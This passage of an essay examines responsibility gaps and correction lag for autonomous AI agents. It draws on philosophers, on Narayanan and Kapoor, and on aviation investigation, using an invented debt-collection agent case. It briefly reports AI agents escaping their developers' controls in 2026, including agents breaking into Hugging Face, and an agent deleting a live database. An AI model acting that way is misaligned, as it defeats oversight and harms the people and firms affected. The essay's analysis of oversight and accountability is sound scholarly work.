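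With this approach, an inspector can find a control gap before the agent has harmed anyone. But someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and often that is the company that wants to sell the machine. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective, and proposes replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

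What would enough control look like? In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapt Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control to machines. They set two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly blame her for its effects.

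An agent can meet the tracking condition without anyone watching it. The collection firm has to be careful partly because it should not ruin the credit of people who don't owe the debt. An agent that stops when two people share a name is responding to that reason. If the agent instead treats a shared name as proof of debt, it fails the condition even if a clerk approves each report, unless the clerk has the time and information to correct the error.

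Tracing requires more than a name on a form. A clerk who clicks "approve" without knowing how the agent finds its matches does not satisfy it, and neither does an engineer who knows the model thoroughly but assumes that the customer will take the blame. In the debt case, the knowledge and the sense of responsibility may belong to people at different firms. If so, the system fails the condition even if it has made no mistakes.

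Even a system that meets both conditions will sometimes go wrong. Tracing then leads to someone who understood the risk and accepted her role, but if the risk was reasonable, she is no more to blame than the head of the rescue team.

### Supervising thousands of agents

Much of the case against responsibility gaps assumes that people can watch a machine and step in. But a 2026 AIhub opinion piece argues that autonomous systems act faster than human oversight can intercept them, and counts this among the causes of an "accountability vacuum". How far this holds depends on what people are trying to supervise.

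Having people check every action would be impractical. Suppose the collection firm runs 1,000 agents and each makes one match a minute, for a total of 60,000 an hour. A reviewer who needs thirty seconds for each match can check 120 an hour, so the firm would need 500 reviewers working without a break, which would probably cost more than keeping the clerks.

The firm can feasibly check a sample of matches to find out whether the error rate has changed. Suppose a reviewer examines 300 random matches from each batch of 10,000, recognises every false one, and stops the agents if she finds three or more. At the usual rate of one error in 500, she would stop them needlessly in about 2% of batches. If a faulty list raised the rate to one in 50, she would stop them in about 94% of batches. She would miss most individual errors, but she would have the kind of control that Himmelreich describes, which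 is over the risk rather than each result.

Speed is still a problem. She needs two and a half hours to check the sample, and in that time the agents make another 150,000 matches, 3,000 of them false at the higher error rate. If the agents send out their reports immediately, she detects the failure too late to prevent much of the harm.

Writers on autonomous weapons distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, from one "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, would prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop, but thinks that some with a human on the loop may be acceptable under restrictive conditions. When a system makes enough decisions, a human who is nominally on the loop can in practice be out of it. The firm's organisation chart puts the reviewer on the loop, but her presence makes practically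 no difference to nearly all of those 150,000 matches.

Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues more optimistically that people can keep control and responsibility if they use such systems to extend their own will. This is plausible when someone gives an agent a narrow task and can tell whether it did what she wanted. It is less plausible for a chain of agents from different firms, where the collection agent's actions depend on a list that another company's agent compiled for its own purposes.

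The firm can, however, hold each batch of reports until the reviewer has finished checking the sample. This would delay them by a few hours, which hardly matters for rent that is months overdue. A manager who knows that agents can fail this way, and sends the reports out unchecked to save those hours, cannot excuse herself by saying the agents were too fast for her. The case for a responsibility gap is stronger in a cyberattack or a battle, where waiting that long might be impossible.

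## Responsibility without fault, and the case for tolerating gaps

A collection firm may take every reasonable precaution and still have its AI agent wrongly report a woman. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that she has a right to an answer even if nobody at the firm was at fault. In his view, AI failures leave too many people responsible for victims to hold them all to account, rather than too few.

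### The lorry driver

Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean answerability. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that type, even if she fulfilled that duty completely. He calls this strict answerability because, like strict liability in law, it doesn't depend on fault. But a strictly answerable person can still escape blame by showing that she took due care, whereas evidence of care makes no difference under strict liability.

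Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the case to describe "agent-regret", the sorrow of a person who wishes his own actions had not contributed to a tragedy. The driver is answerable because he caused the death and everyone who drives has a duty to guard against accidents. The parents may ask him to explain what happened, say what care he took and acknowledge his part in it. A few sentences may be enough. Even if the parents already know he wasn't at fault, Kiener thinks they are entitled to hear it from him.

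Other philosophers who write about answerability generally require more. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for things that reflect the quality of their judgement. This accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement, because he doesn't endorse any reason for hitting the child and has no grounds to drive differently in future.

Kiener replies with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who ought to have taken his children to the beach today, but didn't, should take them tomorrow or make it up to them another way. Similarly, the driver should do the next best thing to avoiding the accident, which includes answering the parents. The comparison is imperfect because the father failed to do what he had reason to do, whereas Kiener accepts that the driver did everything his duty required.

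The more persuasive part of the argument concerns a driver who refuses to answer. If he told the parents that their child's death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them. A passer-by who had merely seen the accident could decline to discuss it without wronging them, even if it was unkind. This difference is hard to explain unless the driver owes the parents something that the passer-by does not. Kiener claims only that strict answerability is the best explanation of such cases.

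### Too many people to ask

Suppose a self-driving lorry hits a pedestrian. Engineers wrote its software, testers simulated unusual situations, compliance staff checked it against safety standards, and a user started it. Kiener thinks they all shared a general duty to guard against collisions and also had duties specific to their roles, such as the testers' duty to include rare scenarios and the user's duty to stay alert.

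He then asks which of them caused the harm, using examples about an engineer called Carol and a car owner called Dan. Carol's software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither would have caused a crash alone, but together they do, so both Carol and Dan are answerable. If Carol's software and Dan's settings had each been enough to cause the crash, both people would count as causes, like Thompson's two managers, and both would be fully responsible. But if Dan's settings cause the crash, and a fault in Carol's backup system would otherwise have caused it a moment later, only Dan has to answer for it, because Carol's fault never took effect.

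For Kiener, even a tiny contribution is enough to make someone answerable. He allows that someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach that person first, but a person either is answerable or isn't. So if a hundred people contributed to a crash, all hundred may be answerable for it. He thinks this creates a dilemma, because nobody has the means to hold a hundred people to account, but singling out a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust.

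In the debt case, the woman who lost her mortgage offer could write to the data supplier, the developer, the integrator, the collection firm and the clerk who uploaded the list. The supplier might admit that some of its records had no dates of birth, and the clerk might say that she uploaded the only list she had. Even if all five replied honestly, the woman might still not know why the agent picked her, because none of them saw the whole process.

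Ranking the five by how much they contributed does not help much. If each of them was necessary for the error, they rank equally under a theory that defines causes as whatever made the difference. Kiener also mentions a theory on which causing something means transferring energy to it, but that theory is hard to apply to a missing date of birth.

The dilemma is less severe than it looks, though, because asking someone for an explanation is not like punishing them. It would be unjust to fine only one of a hundred equally guilty people, but a hospital can choose one surgeon to explain a failed operation to the patient's family without wronging that surgeon. The woman can likewise fairly ask the collection firm first, since it sent the report, has her file and can get information from its suppliers more easily than she can. If the firm doesn't know why the model failed, it can at least tell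 her who might.

Some philosophers spread responsibility even more widely. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a practice of justifying our actions to the people they affect. Following Karl-Otto Apel, she argues that everyone in public discussion shares a responsibility to notice problems and ensure that someone is assigned to solve them. She also draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young's argument that people who contribute to structural injustice, or benefit from the institutions behind it, share responsibility for it even if they could escape liability by pleading ignorance or powerlessness.

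This covers people whom Kiener's condition leaves out. A citizen who has never heard of the collection firm did not cause the false report, but he may share a duty to support rules that give victims somewhere to complain. But if everyone shares the responsibility, the woman still does not know whom to ask. Shared responsibility helps her only if people act on it by setting up an institution that has to reply, which Apel's account allows.

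### Parents, pets and programmers

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) accepts that often nobody is to blame when an autonomous system causes harm, but argues that the computing professionals who built it still have to take responsibility. He compares them to the parents of a young child who angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. We expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had misunderstood something about being parents.

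Goetze explains this through "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins. The parents have shaped how their child behaves, and computing professionals similarly choose a system's training data, set the goals it learns to pursue and decide when its training is complete. Their choices influence its behaviour even when they cannot predict it. When the system causes harm, they should therefore take on some of the duties a culprit would have, such as apologising, explaining what happened and, where possible, offering compensation.

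Developers should also adjust the system to prevent a repetition and review how they built it. This matters because a developer whose agent misidentified someone usually has something to fix, while the lorry driver has no reason to drive differently. Goetze also gives a reason why the duty falls on computing professionals in particular, which he thinks their codes of conduct do not provide. He notes that these codes are weak anyway, because a professional body can expel a member but cannot stop her from working in the field.

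Goetze's measure of an entanglement's strength seems less convincing. He holds that strength depends on how important the connection is to a person's identity, and that strong entanglements create duties while weak ones create only reasons. This explains why parents owe more for their children than citizens do for their governments. But it also suggests that an engineer who takes pride in her agent owes its victims more than a colleague who did identical work only for the salary. A better measure would be how much each person shaped the agent and can still change it.

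Even on this improved measure, being entangled does not give someone the means to put things right. An engineer might owe the woman an apology without having the money to compensate her or access to her credit file. Entanglement also does not determine which of several entangled people should act first.

### Volunteering to answer

A person might solve this last problem by volunteering to take responsibility. In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, Kiener (2022) asks whether someone can become responsible for a harm by declaring that she is, much as a patient makes an operation permissible by consenting to it. Kiener rejects Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that a commander accept blame in advance for her robots, because blame implies fault. If the commander was at fault, she was already to blame without the declaration. If she wasn't, her declaration cannot make blame appropriate,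 just as people don't become worthy of hatred by announcing that they are.

But Kiener thinks that people can make themselves answerable, either before or after the harm. He bases this on the philosopher David Owens's argument that promises bind us because people have an interest in controlling what others are obliged to do. If my friend promises to help me move house, I can hold him to it or release him. Kiener argues that victims have a similar interest in somebody owing them an explanation, which they can then insist on or waive. This gives them an active part in what happens afterwards, and is a way of acknowledging that the harm was more than a misfortune for an insurer to handle.

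Only people who helped to develop or use the system can take responsibility in this way. If a stranger claimed responsibility for a crash, the victims might reasonably feel insulted, or suspect him of protecting someone else. Kiener suggests looking for a person who was close to the harm and made an important contribution to it. These criteria can conflict, because a user is normally closer to the harm but a developer may have contributed more.

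This proposal does more than the others to help a victim know whom to ask. In his 2024 article, Kiener uses it to escape the dilemma of abundance, because victims can single out a volunteer without treating her unjustly. In the debt case, a manager at the collection firm could identify herself to the woman and promise to answer her questions.

The manager's declaration would not make her blameworthy. Since nothing guarantees that anyone will volunteer, Kiener suggests making answerability a condition of some jobs. This would help the woman a great deal if the job gave the manager the power to obtain the developer's records, suspend the agent and have the false report withdrawn. Without those powers, the manager could offer sympathy but would know little more than the woman does.

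Accepting responsibility without fault also carries a danger that Thompson saw in politics, where the search for anyone else responsible often stops once a minister "takes full responsibility". Kiener tries to avoid this by leaving the question of blame open until people have given their answers, which may reveal that somebody was at fault. This works only if the investigation continues after someone declares responsibility.

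### Letting machines make tragic choices

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. In 2016 he had worried that robots would leave people's desire for retribution unsatisfied. In the later paper he considers the burden on a person who faces a tragic choice, where every option leaves an important moral demand unmet.

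Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. She could persuade herself that the choice was easy, pass it to someone else, or make it herself and bear the psychological consequences. Danaher calls this last option "responsibilisation". If she passes the choice to a colleague, he has to bear those consequences. A machine doesn't suffer them, which is presumably why Danaher thinks that machines make delegation less burdensome. But we get this benefit only if we accept some responsibility gaps, because a doctor who has to answer for the machine's choice as though she had made it still bears the burden.

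This argument applies to relatively few AI failures. The decision to report the woman in the debt case was not a tragic choice, because it depended on whether she owed rent, and she did not. Companies would also have an incentive to describe avoidable harms as tragic ones. A hospital may have only one ventilator because its managers refused to buy another. A doctor who dreads choosing between patients has a strong reason to complain about that refusal, and a machine that made the choice for her would remove some of the pressure on the managers to buy one.

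The hospital could spare the doctor the choice and still have someone answerable for it. Its managers could publish the rule that the machine follows and defend it before anyone needs a ventilator. Defending a general rule is probably less distressing than choosing between two patients, so this would keep much of the benefit that Danaher wants. His argument also doesn't imply that families should go without compensation. He is more concerned with moral responsibility than with legal liability, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

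### What victims lose when nobody is to blame

Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks why a gap would be a problem. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* (2022) points out that on some views, being responsible for a harm means deserving blame for it. On those views, a gap would mean only that nobody deserves blame, and it is not obvious why that would be bad. The answer depends on the interests that blame is supposed to serve.

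The woman in the debt case has an interest in an explanation. She needs someone who can find out what happened and has to tell her, but that person need not be at fault. The more serious obstacle is that there may be no explanation to find. Buddeberg argues that if nobody can understand why a system reached a conclusion, a human overseer cannot justify it, and can at best explain why or how people used the system. That might still help the woman, because she could ask what evidence the firm had that its agent was reliable.

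She also needs redress, but neither a corrected credit record nor compensation has to wait for a finding of fault.

Blame can't deter carelessness in a true gap, because everyone was already as careful as one could reasonably expect. The danger is that careless firms will claim that their failures were gaps too, and people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful. Suppose AI agents make 100 false reports, of which 80 result from carelessness and 20 are nobody's fault. If firms can persuade investigators that half of the careless ones were unforeseeable, 60 cases will look like gaps, but 40 of these will have resulted from carelessness. The more willing people are to accept gaps, the easier it will be for firms to do this.

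The same danger affects answerability. The lorry driver can say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control, and Kiener thinks this may be enough when he is clearly not at fault. But a negligent firm could give the same answer, so its victims need someone independent to check it.

Finally, victims have an interest in respect, which is the basis of Sparrow's objection to killings for which nobody can be responsible. The lorry driver's case suggests that the disrespect lies in ignoring them. The driver respects the parents by answering them, and blaming him would add an injustice to their loss. If a machine had killed the child, the people who built and ran it could show respect in the same way.

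Kiener goes further, arguing that it is unclear why we would still need blame once we have a fair and workable practice of answering to one another. This is too strong as a general claim, since people who ignore repeated complaints deserve more than a request for an explanation. But he allows blame when answers reveal fault, and with that qualification his position is a good reply to Königs. When nobody did anything wrong, victims lose something if nobody will answer them, but they lose nothing they were owed if nobody is blamed.

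### Whether being or holding responsible comes first

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), think the debate has made little progress because it rests on an older disagreement. On one view, whether a person is responsible depends on facts about her, such as whether she had control, and others may hold her responsible only if she is. Resentment and other reactive attitudes are, on this view, at best a good guide to those facts. The opposite view, which many philosophers find in Strawson, is that our practices of holding people responsible determine who is responsible.

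One objection to the Strawsonian view is that people's practices can be mistaken. Toddlers would not become blameworthy if everybody started blaming them. Defenders usually reply that a reaction has to be fitting as well as common.

Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors by the language they use. The first row of this table lists those who base responsibility on capacities such as control or autonomy, and the second lists those who base it on changing social practices.

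| | There is a gap | There is no gap |
|---|---|---|
| Being responsible comes first | Sparrow, Heather Roff | Danaher (2016), Steven Kraaijeveld, Himmelreich |
| Holding responsible comes first | None found | Tigard, Mark Coeckelbergh |

This helps to explain why Sparrow and Tigard seem to talk past each other. Tigard says our practices are flexible enough to cope with AI, but flexible practices cannot give commanders the control that Sparrow thinks they lack. For Tigard, a missing capacity matters only if it changes how we should treat one another.

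Some surveys find that people blame robots. Sparrow and Himmelreich can treat these reactions as mistakes, though they should explain what the mistake is. Tigard can't dismiss them as easily, because if our practices determine who is responsible, robots might be responsible too. He could reply that blaming a robot is understandable but not fitting, like fearing a piece of wood that looks like a snake. But he would then have to say what makes blame fitting without simply appealing to control.

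Some authors do not fit the table well. In 2022, Danaher presumably accepts that gaps exist, since he welcomes some of them. Matthias, whom Oimann and Tollon do not classify, explains responsibility partly through Strawson's reactive attitudes but also requires control, so he may belong in the empty cell. Kiener makes answerability depend on facts about a person, but he also thinks that people can take and negotiate some forms of responsibility. Goetze starts from what we already expect of parents and pet owners, which puts him nearer to Tigard. Oimann and Tollon suggest, as a bridge between the camps, Michael McKenna's view that being responsible and holding someone responsible depend on each other and neither comes first.

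Oimann and Tollon report that Himmelreich and Köhler propose changing the question to what role the concept of responsibility should play, since the people who use the concept can decide what it ought to contain. A society could then adopt a concept that made deployers answerable for their agents' mistakes, but it would still need a reason to prefer that concept to one that excused deployers.

Several disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on whether being responsible or holding responsible comes first. Sparrow and Himmelreich both put being responsible first, but they disagree about whether control over a risk is enough. The table also does not show who thinks that gaps matter. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts authors into those who doubt that gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who worry about them. Königs fits neither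 row easily because, as Oimann and Tollon acknowledge, he thinks the difficulty lies in finding out how responsible each person is. In the debt case, investigators could learn much about each person's responsibility from emails and test results without settling whether being or holding responsible comes first.

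## The claim that institutions can correct AI failures in time

The collection agent will keep reporting the wrong people until somebody stops it, whatever philosophers decide about blame. If institutions reliably found and fixed such failures early, a few harms with nobody to blame might be easier to accept. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave reasons for this kind of confidence in institutions.

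### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim

The 2025 essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), that AI may change work as much as electricity did, but that bottlenecks will spread the change over decades. The essay describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. It presents this as the median outcome rather than a certainty, and leaves out military AI.

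Much of the argument rests on slow adoption. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build products around it, and then organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, in fields such as criminal justice and child protection. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical models, partly because complex models are hard to test for every situation they will meet. Their example is a tool for detecting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made. The example supports caution about complex models, but it also shows that hospitals sometimes adopt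 a tool before there is good evidence that it works.

Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid accidents. Among self-driving car developers, Waymo was the most cautious and became the most successful, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these results. But four companies are a small sample, and the fourth, Tesla, had also been aggressive and was still in business. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets often fail. Meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies once competed by neglecting safety because other people bore the cost, and they stopped when regulation made them bear it themselves.

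They are less confident about liability. They think it suits AI better than trying to identify every risk in advance, but it runs into uncertainty about what caused a harm. They put more weight on resilience, meaning preparations that limit the damage when something goes wrong. These include early-warning systems, compulsory reports of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers, and "circuit breakers" that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold. American regulators introduced new circuit breakers for share trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market fall to which automated trading may have contributed. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a similar case for resilience, arguing that damaging AI incidents may become persistent.

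Narayanan and Kapoor's later writing attaches more conditions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) says that resilience takes investment and planning, and calls the American government's record on it underwhelming. It also points out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, which they published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2026, responds to AI agents that had escaped their developers' controls. It argues that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and calls for standards for how those companies govern themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor are "cautiously optimistic" that, with the right investment and policies, methods of control can keep pace with what agents can do.

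Narayanan and Kapoor say that societies usually have time to respond to a new technology, but that this time helps only if somebody uses it to prepare. They do not say that institutions will catch every failure before it multiplies. The incidents of 2026 also exposed a limit to the argument that slow adoption gives institutions time to respond. The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which was still evaluating them, so the delay between a product's release and its wide use gave no protection.

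### What correcting a failure involves

Correction lag is the time from the start of a failure to its repair. Dividing the correction process into steps makes it easier to see what could delay it and whether any step has to wait for someone to identify a culprit.

| Step | In the debt case | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure | The firm learns that its agent reported a woman who owes nothing | Complaints, sampling or monitoring |
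| Trace its source | Investigators find that the list of tenants had no dates of birth | Records of what each agent received and did |
| Give someone the duty and power to act | A named manager can stop the agent | Authority, and enough information to use it |
| Repair it | The firm adds a date-of-birth check and withdraws the false reports | Access to the agent and to the victims' files |
| Spread the lesson | The developer warns its other customers | A channel between companies and a reason to use it |

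None of these steps always requires a culprit. The error comes from a missing column in a list, and the firm can add it even if nobody is at fault. The manager who makes the repair may have joined the company last week. She needs an assigned duty, which is a form of forward-looking responsibility, and the power to carry it out.

Sometimes, however, the source of a failure is someone's conduct. If a supervisor ignored several complaints about mistaken identity, a date-of-birth check will fix this error, but she may still ignore complaints about the next one. Investigators then have to establish what she did, for the reason Thompson gave in criticising the September 11 commission.

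The third step is the most likely to fail without anyone noticing. It fails when the person with authority lacks the understanding to use it, as in the approvals that *The Responsibility Vacuum* describes. It also fails when people see the problem but those with the power to stop it do not want to. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, went on raising unlawful welfare debts for years after complaints began.

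Someone also needs a motive to take these steps. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies have one because they will lose customers, money or licences if their products hurt people. For this to work, the public or a regulator must be able to connect the harm to the company, but they need not identify a blameworthy individual inside it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge how much depends on this connection in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the product failed, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute whether social media feeds cause the harms that critics attribute to them, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

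The debt case falls between the two. The false report carries the collection firm's name, so anyone who reads the credit file can see where it came from. But a person whose bank quietly offers her a worse interest rate may never look at the file, and so never contact the firm.

### How aviation separates correction from blame

Aviation provides the best evidence that institutions can correct failures without first finding someone to blame. An international standard, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation, not blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but does not regulate airlines, so it has no rules to defend. It publishes a probable cause and a list of recommendations, and by law, its conclusions can't be used in lawsuits for damages. Another agency, the Federal Aviation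 Administration, decides whether to make a recommendation compulsory. Victims can still sue and prosecutors can still bring charges, but the failure can be corrected before those cases are resolved.

How fast investigators can trace a fault depends heavily on their records. In 1991 a Boeing 737 crashed at Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. Its flight data recorder stored only five kinds of measurement, and the US National Transportation Safety Board could not determine the cause. Another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132. After more than four years, the board concluded that a jammed valve had probably moved the rudder in the opposite direction to the one the pilots commanded, and it later attributed the first crash to the same fault. Investigators could conclude that the rudder system needed changing without showing that anyone had been careless. But a better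 recorder on the first aircraft might have led them to the valve before the second crash.

Crash investigators learn only from failures that have already killed people. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's pilots.

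In 1976 the FAA created a confidential reporting scheme and asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to run it. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe mistakes and hazards, and NASA removes their names and circulates warnings. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty for it. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, but the FAA gives up punishing most honest mistakes so that people will report them.

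Flying has become much safer since then. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Investigation and reporting don't account for all of the decline, because aircraft, navigation and training also improved over the same period. But some of those improvements came from investigators' recommendations, so the causes are hard to separate.

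The most serious recent failure of this system occurred at the step that requires power to act. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Within weeks, investigators suspected that faulty sensor data had led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Regulators around the world grounded the model within days, and American airlines could not fly it again until late 2020. The authorities had detected and largely traced the problem before the second crash, but they did not use their power to ground the aircraft in time.

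Some aviation safety practices transfer fairly easily to AI agents. A developer can record every message an agent receives and every action it takes, which is more than any flight recorder stores about a pilot. It can also suspend all copies of a hosted model at once, whereas grounding an aircraft type strands thousands of passengers. Aviation's institutions are harder to reproduce. Narayanan and Kapoor note that aviation regulators have held AI to existing safety standards because they can penalise companies that fall short. A debt-collection agent may have no regulator with comparable powers or expertise, and the companies in the chain may not have to show outsiders their records.

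The European Union's AI Act creates part of a reporting system by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that this duty depends on an uncertain definition of a serious incident, and recommends a broader reading and stronger incentives to report voluntarily. The TWA crash shows why voluntary reports matter. United's crew harmed nobody, so a rule that covered only serious harm would not have required them to report, but their report could have saved 92 people.

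### The accountability vacuum

Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that AI agents disrupt the mechanisms on which confidence in institutions depends. They use "accountability vacuum" for a situation in which a system can take consequential actions faster than anyone can attribute responsibility or put the harm right. They attribute it to three causes: no single actor controls the whole chain of causes, agents act faster than human overseers can intercept them, and existing legal and ethical norms do not fit the ways agents fail. They say the usual methods of finding fault assume human agents, sequential decisions, and causes that people can understand.

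When a failure has distributed causes, it can be harder to trace it and assign someone to fix it. Medsker and Virmani write that when an agent fails, the failure is "everyone’s and no one’s". But they also insist that calling an agent "autonomous" hides human decisions. If it deletes a company's live database, a person defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. These two points are in tension. If those decisions can be found, an engineer can withdraw the permission the same day, whatever a court later decides about who should have known better.

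Aircraft accidents also have many causes, and investigators can sort them out. Failures involving AI agents are harder to trace because the evidence may be divided among several companies, and may not explain the failure even when someone collects it. Kolt (2026) applies the law and economics of agency, which study the problems of getting one person to act faithfully for another. He argues that the standard solutions of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure, including measures to make agents visible to those who govern them. This proposal implies that tracing is achievable, but that much of what it needs has yet to be built.

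Speed is a more serious problem for correction than for blame, because a court can examine a split-second event at length, while a supervisor has to act before the harm occurs. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* observes that organisations normally assign responsibility at identifiable points of decision, and that an agent may merge several of these into one continuous run. By the time a person sees the result, it may be too late to intervene. Suppose the collection firm used to have one clerk match names, another approve each match and a third send the report. If an agent does all three in a second, nobody has a chance to object before the report goes out.

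Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people cannot approve every action, and they expect that anyone who tries will end up approving actions without scrutiny. They would rely instead on automatic stops, limits on what a system can reach, and actions that people can reverse. These work at machine speed, so they answer much of the objection. But an automatic stop responds only to what someone thought to measure. One that halts the collection agent when it sends unusually many reports would not react if the agent sent the usual number about the wrong people. Some actions are also hard to reverse. The firm can withdraw its report to the credit bureau but can't make the bank repeat the mortgage offer.

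The argument from missing norms is that if neither law nor custom says which company must investigate an error between two agents, each can reasonably wait for the other. Medsker and Virmani add that governments have been retreating, since the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive and postponed much of the enforcement of the AI Act to 2027 and 2028. Existing law still covers some cases. George Mason University (2026) gives DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer", as an example of how exaggerated claims of autonomy leave no clear responsible party and no obvious remedy. Yet the US Federal Trade Commission took action against the company because its product did not perform as advertised, and it needed no theory of machine agency to do so. The same approach would be harder to use against two firms that had each described their agents honestly.

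### How much a shorter delay is worth

The harm a faulty agent does depends partly on how long the firm takes to correct it. Suppose an agent harms 10 people a day and the firm takes 60 days to repair it, so that 600 people are harmed in total. Repairing it in 30 days would halve that number to 300.

Now suppose the daily number starts at 10 but doubles every 15 days, perhaps because the firm keeps adding agents or other firms copy its system. If the number grows smoothly, the total after *L* days with a doubling time of *D* days is

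10 × (*D* / ln 2) × (2^(*L*/*D*) − 1).

With *D* = 15, this comes to about 3,250 people over 60 days and about 650 over 30, so halving the lag in this case prevents four fifths of the harm. Even a repair on day 45 would cut the total by more than half, to about 1,510, because most of the people are harmed near the end of the 60 days.

This also makes more precise the idea that slow adoption gives institutions time to respond. If the daily number doubled every 60 days instead of every 15, the failure would harm about 870 people during the same 60-day lag, roughly a quarter as many, even though the institutions responded no faster. Such growth cannot continue forever, since a firm eventually runs out of debtors, so the formula is a guide only to the early stage of a failure.

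The firm can also stop the harm before it finishes the repair. Suppose it detects the problem on day 20 but needs another 40 days to trace and fix it. If it pauses the agent immediately, about 330 people are harmed in total, compared with about 3,250 if the agent keeps running during those 40 days. Regulators faced the same choice after the first 737 MAX crash. A pause requires only good reason to think that something is wrong and somebody with the power to act on it, so it doesn't have to wait until the firm knows the cause or who is responsible. But a pause can't prevent harm that happens before anyone notices the failure. If the failure stays hidden until day 50, even an immediate pause leaves nearly 2,000 people harmed.

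Fear of blame can therefore increase the harm. Suppose a clerk could report a problem in time for a repair on day 30 but waits two weeks because she expects to lose her job. The total then rises from about 650 to nearly 1,500. Protecting her from punishment might save more people than punishing her.

Protection can also do harm, because people who expect no consequences may take less care. Suppose a promise not to punish honest mistakes halves the correction lag from 60 days to 30, but makes failures three times as common. If harm grows as in the example, three short failures hurt about 1,950 people, compared with 3,250 for one long failure, so the promise is worth making. If harm is steady, the three short failures hurt 900 people, compared with 600, and the firm does better to keep the threat of punishment. Aviation limits this risk by refusing protection for deliberate violations, which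 requires somebody to decide whether a particular mistake was honest.

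## Blame and correction in the Tempe crash and Robodebt

The debt case is invented, so its error rates and delays are assumptions. Published findings from official investigations of two real failures show who contributed, who took the blame, how long correction took and who paid. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. From 2015 to 2019, an Australian government scheme called Robodebt used an automated calculation to demand money from welfare recipients.

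### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with one employee behind the wheel, hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Federal investigators used data from the car to reconstruct the seconds before impact, which the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes in detail.

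| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
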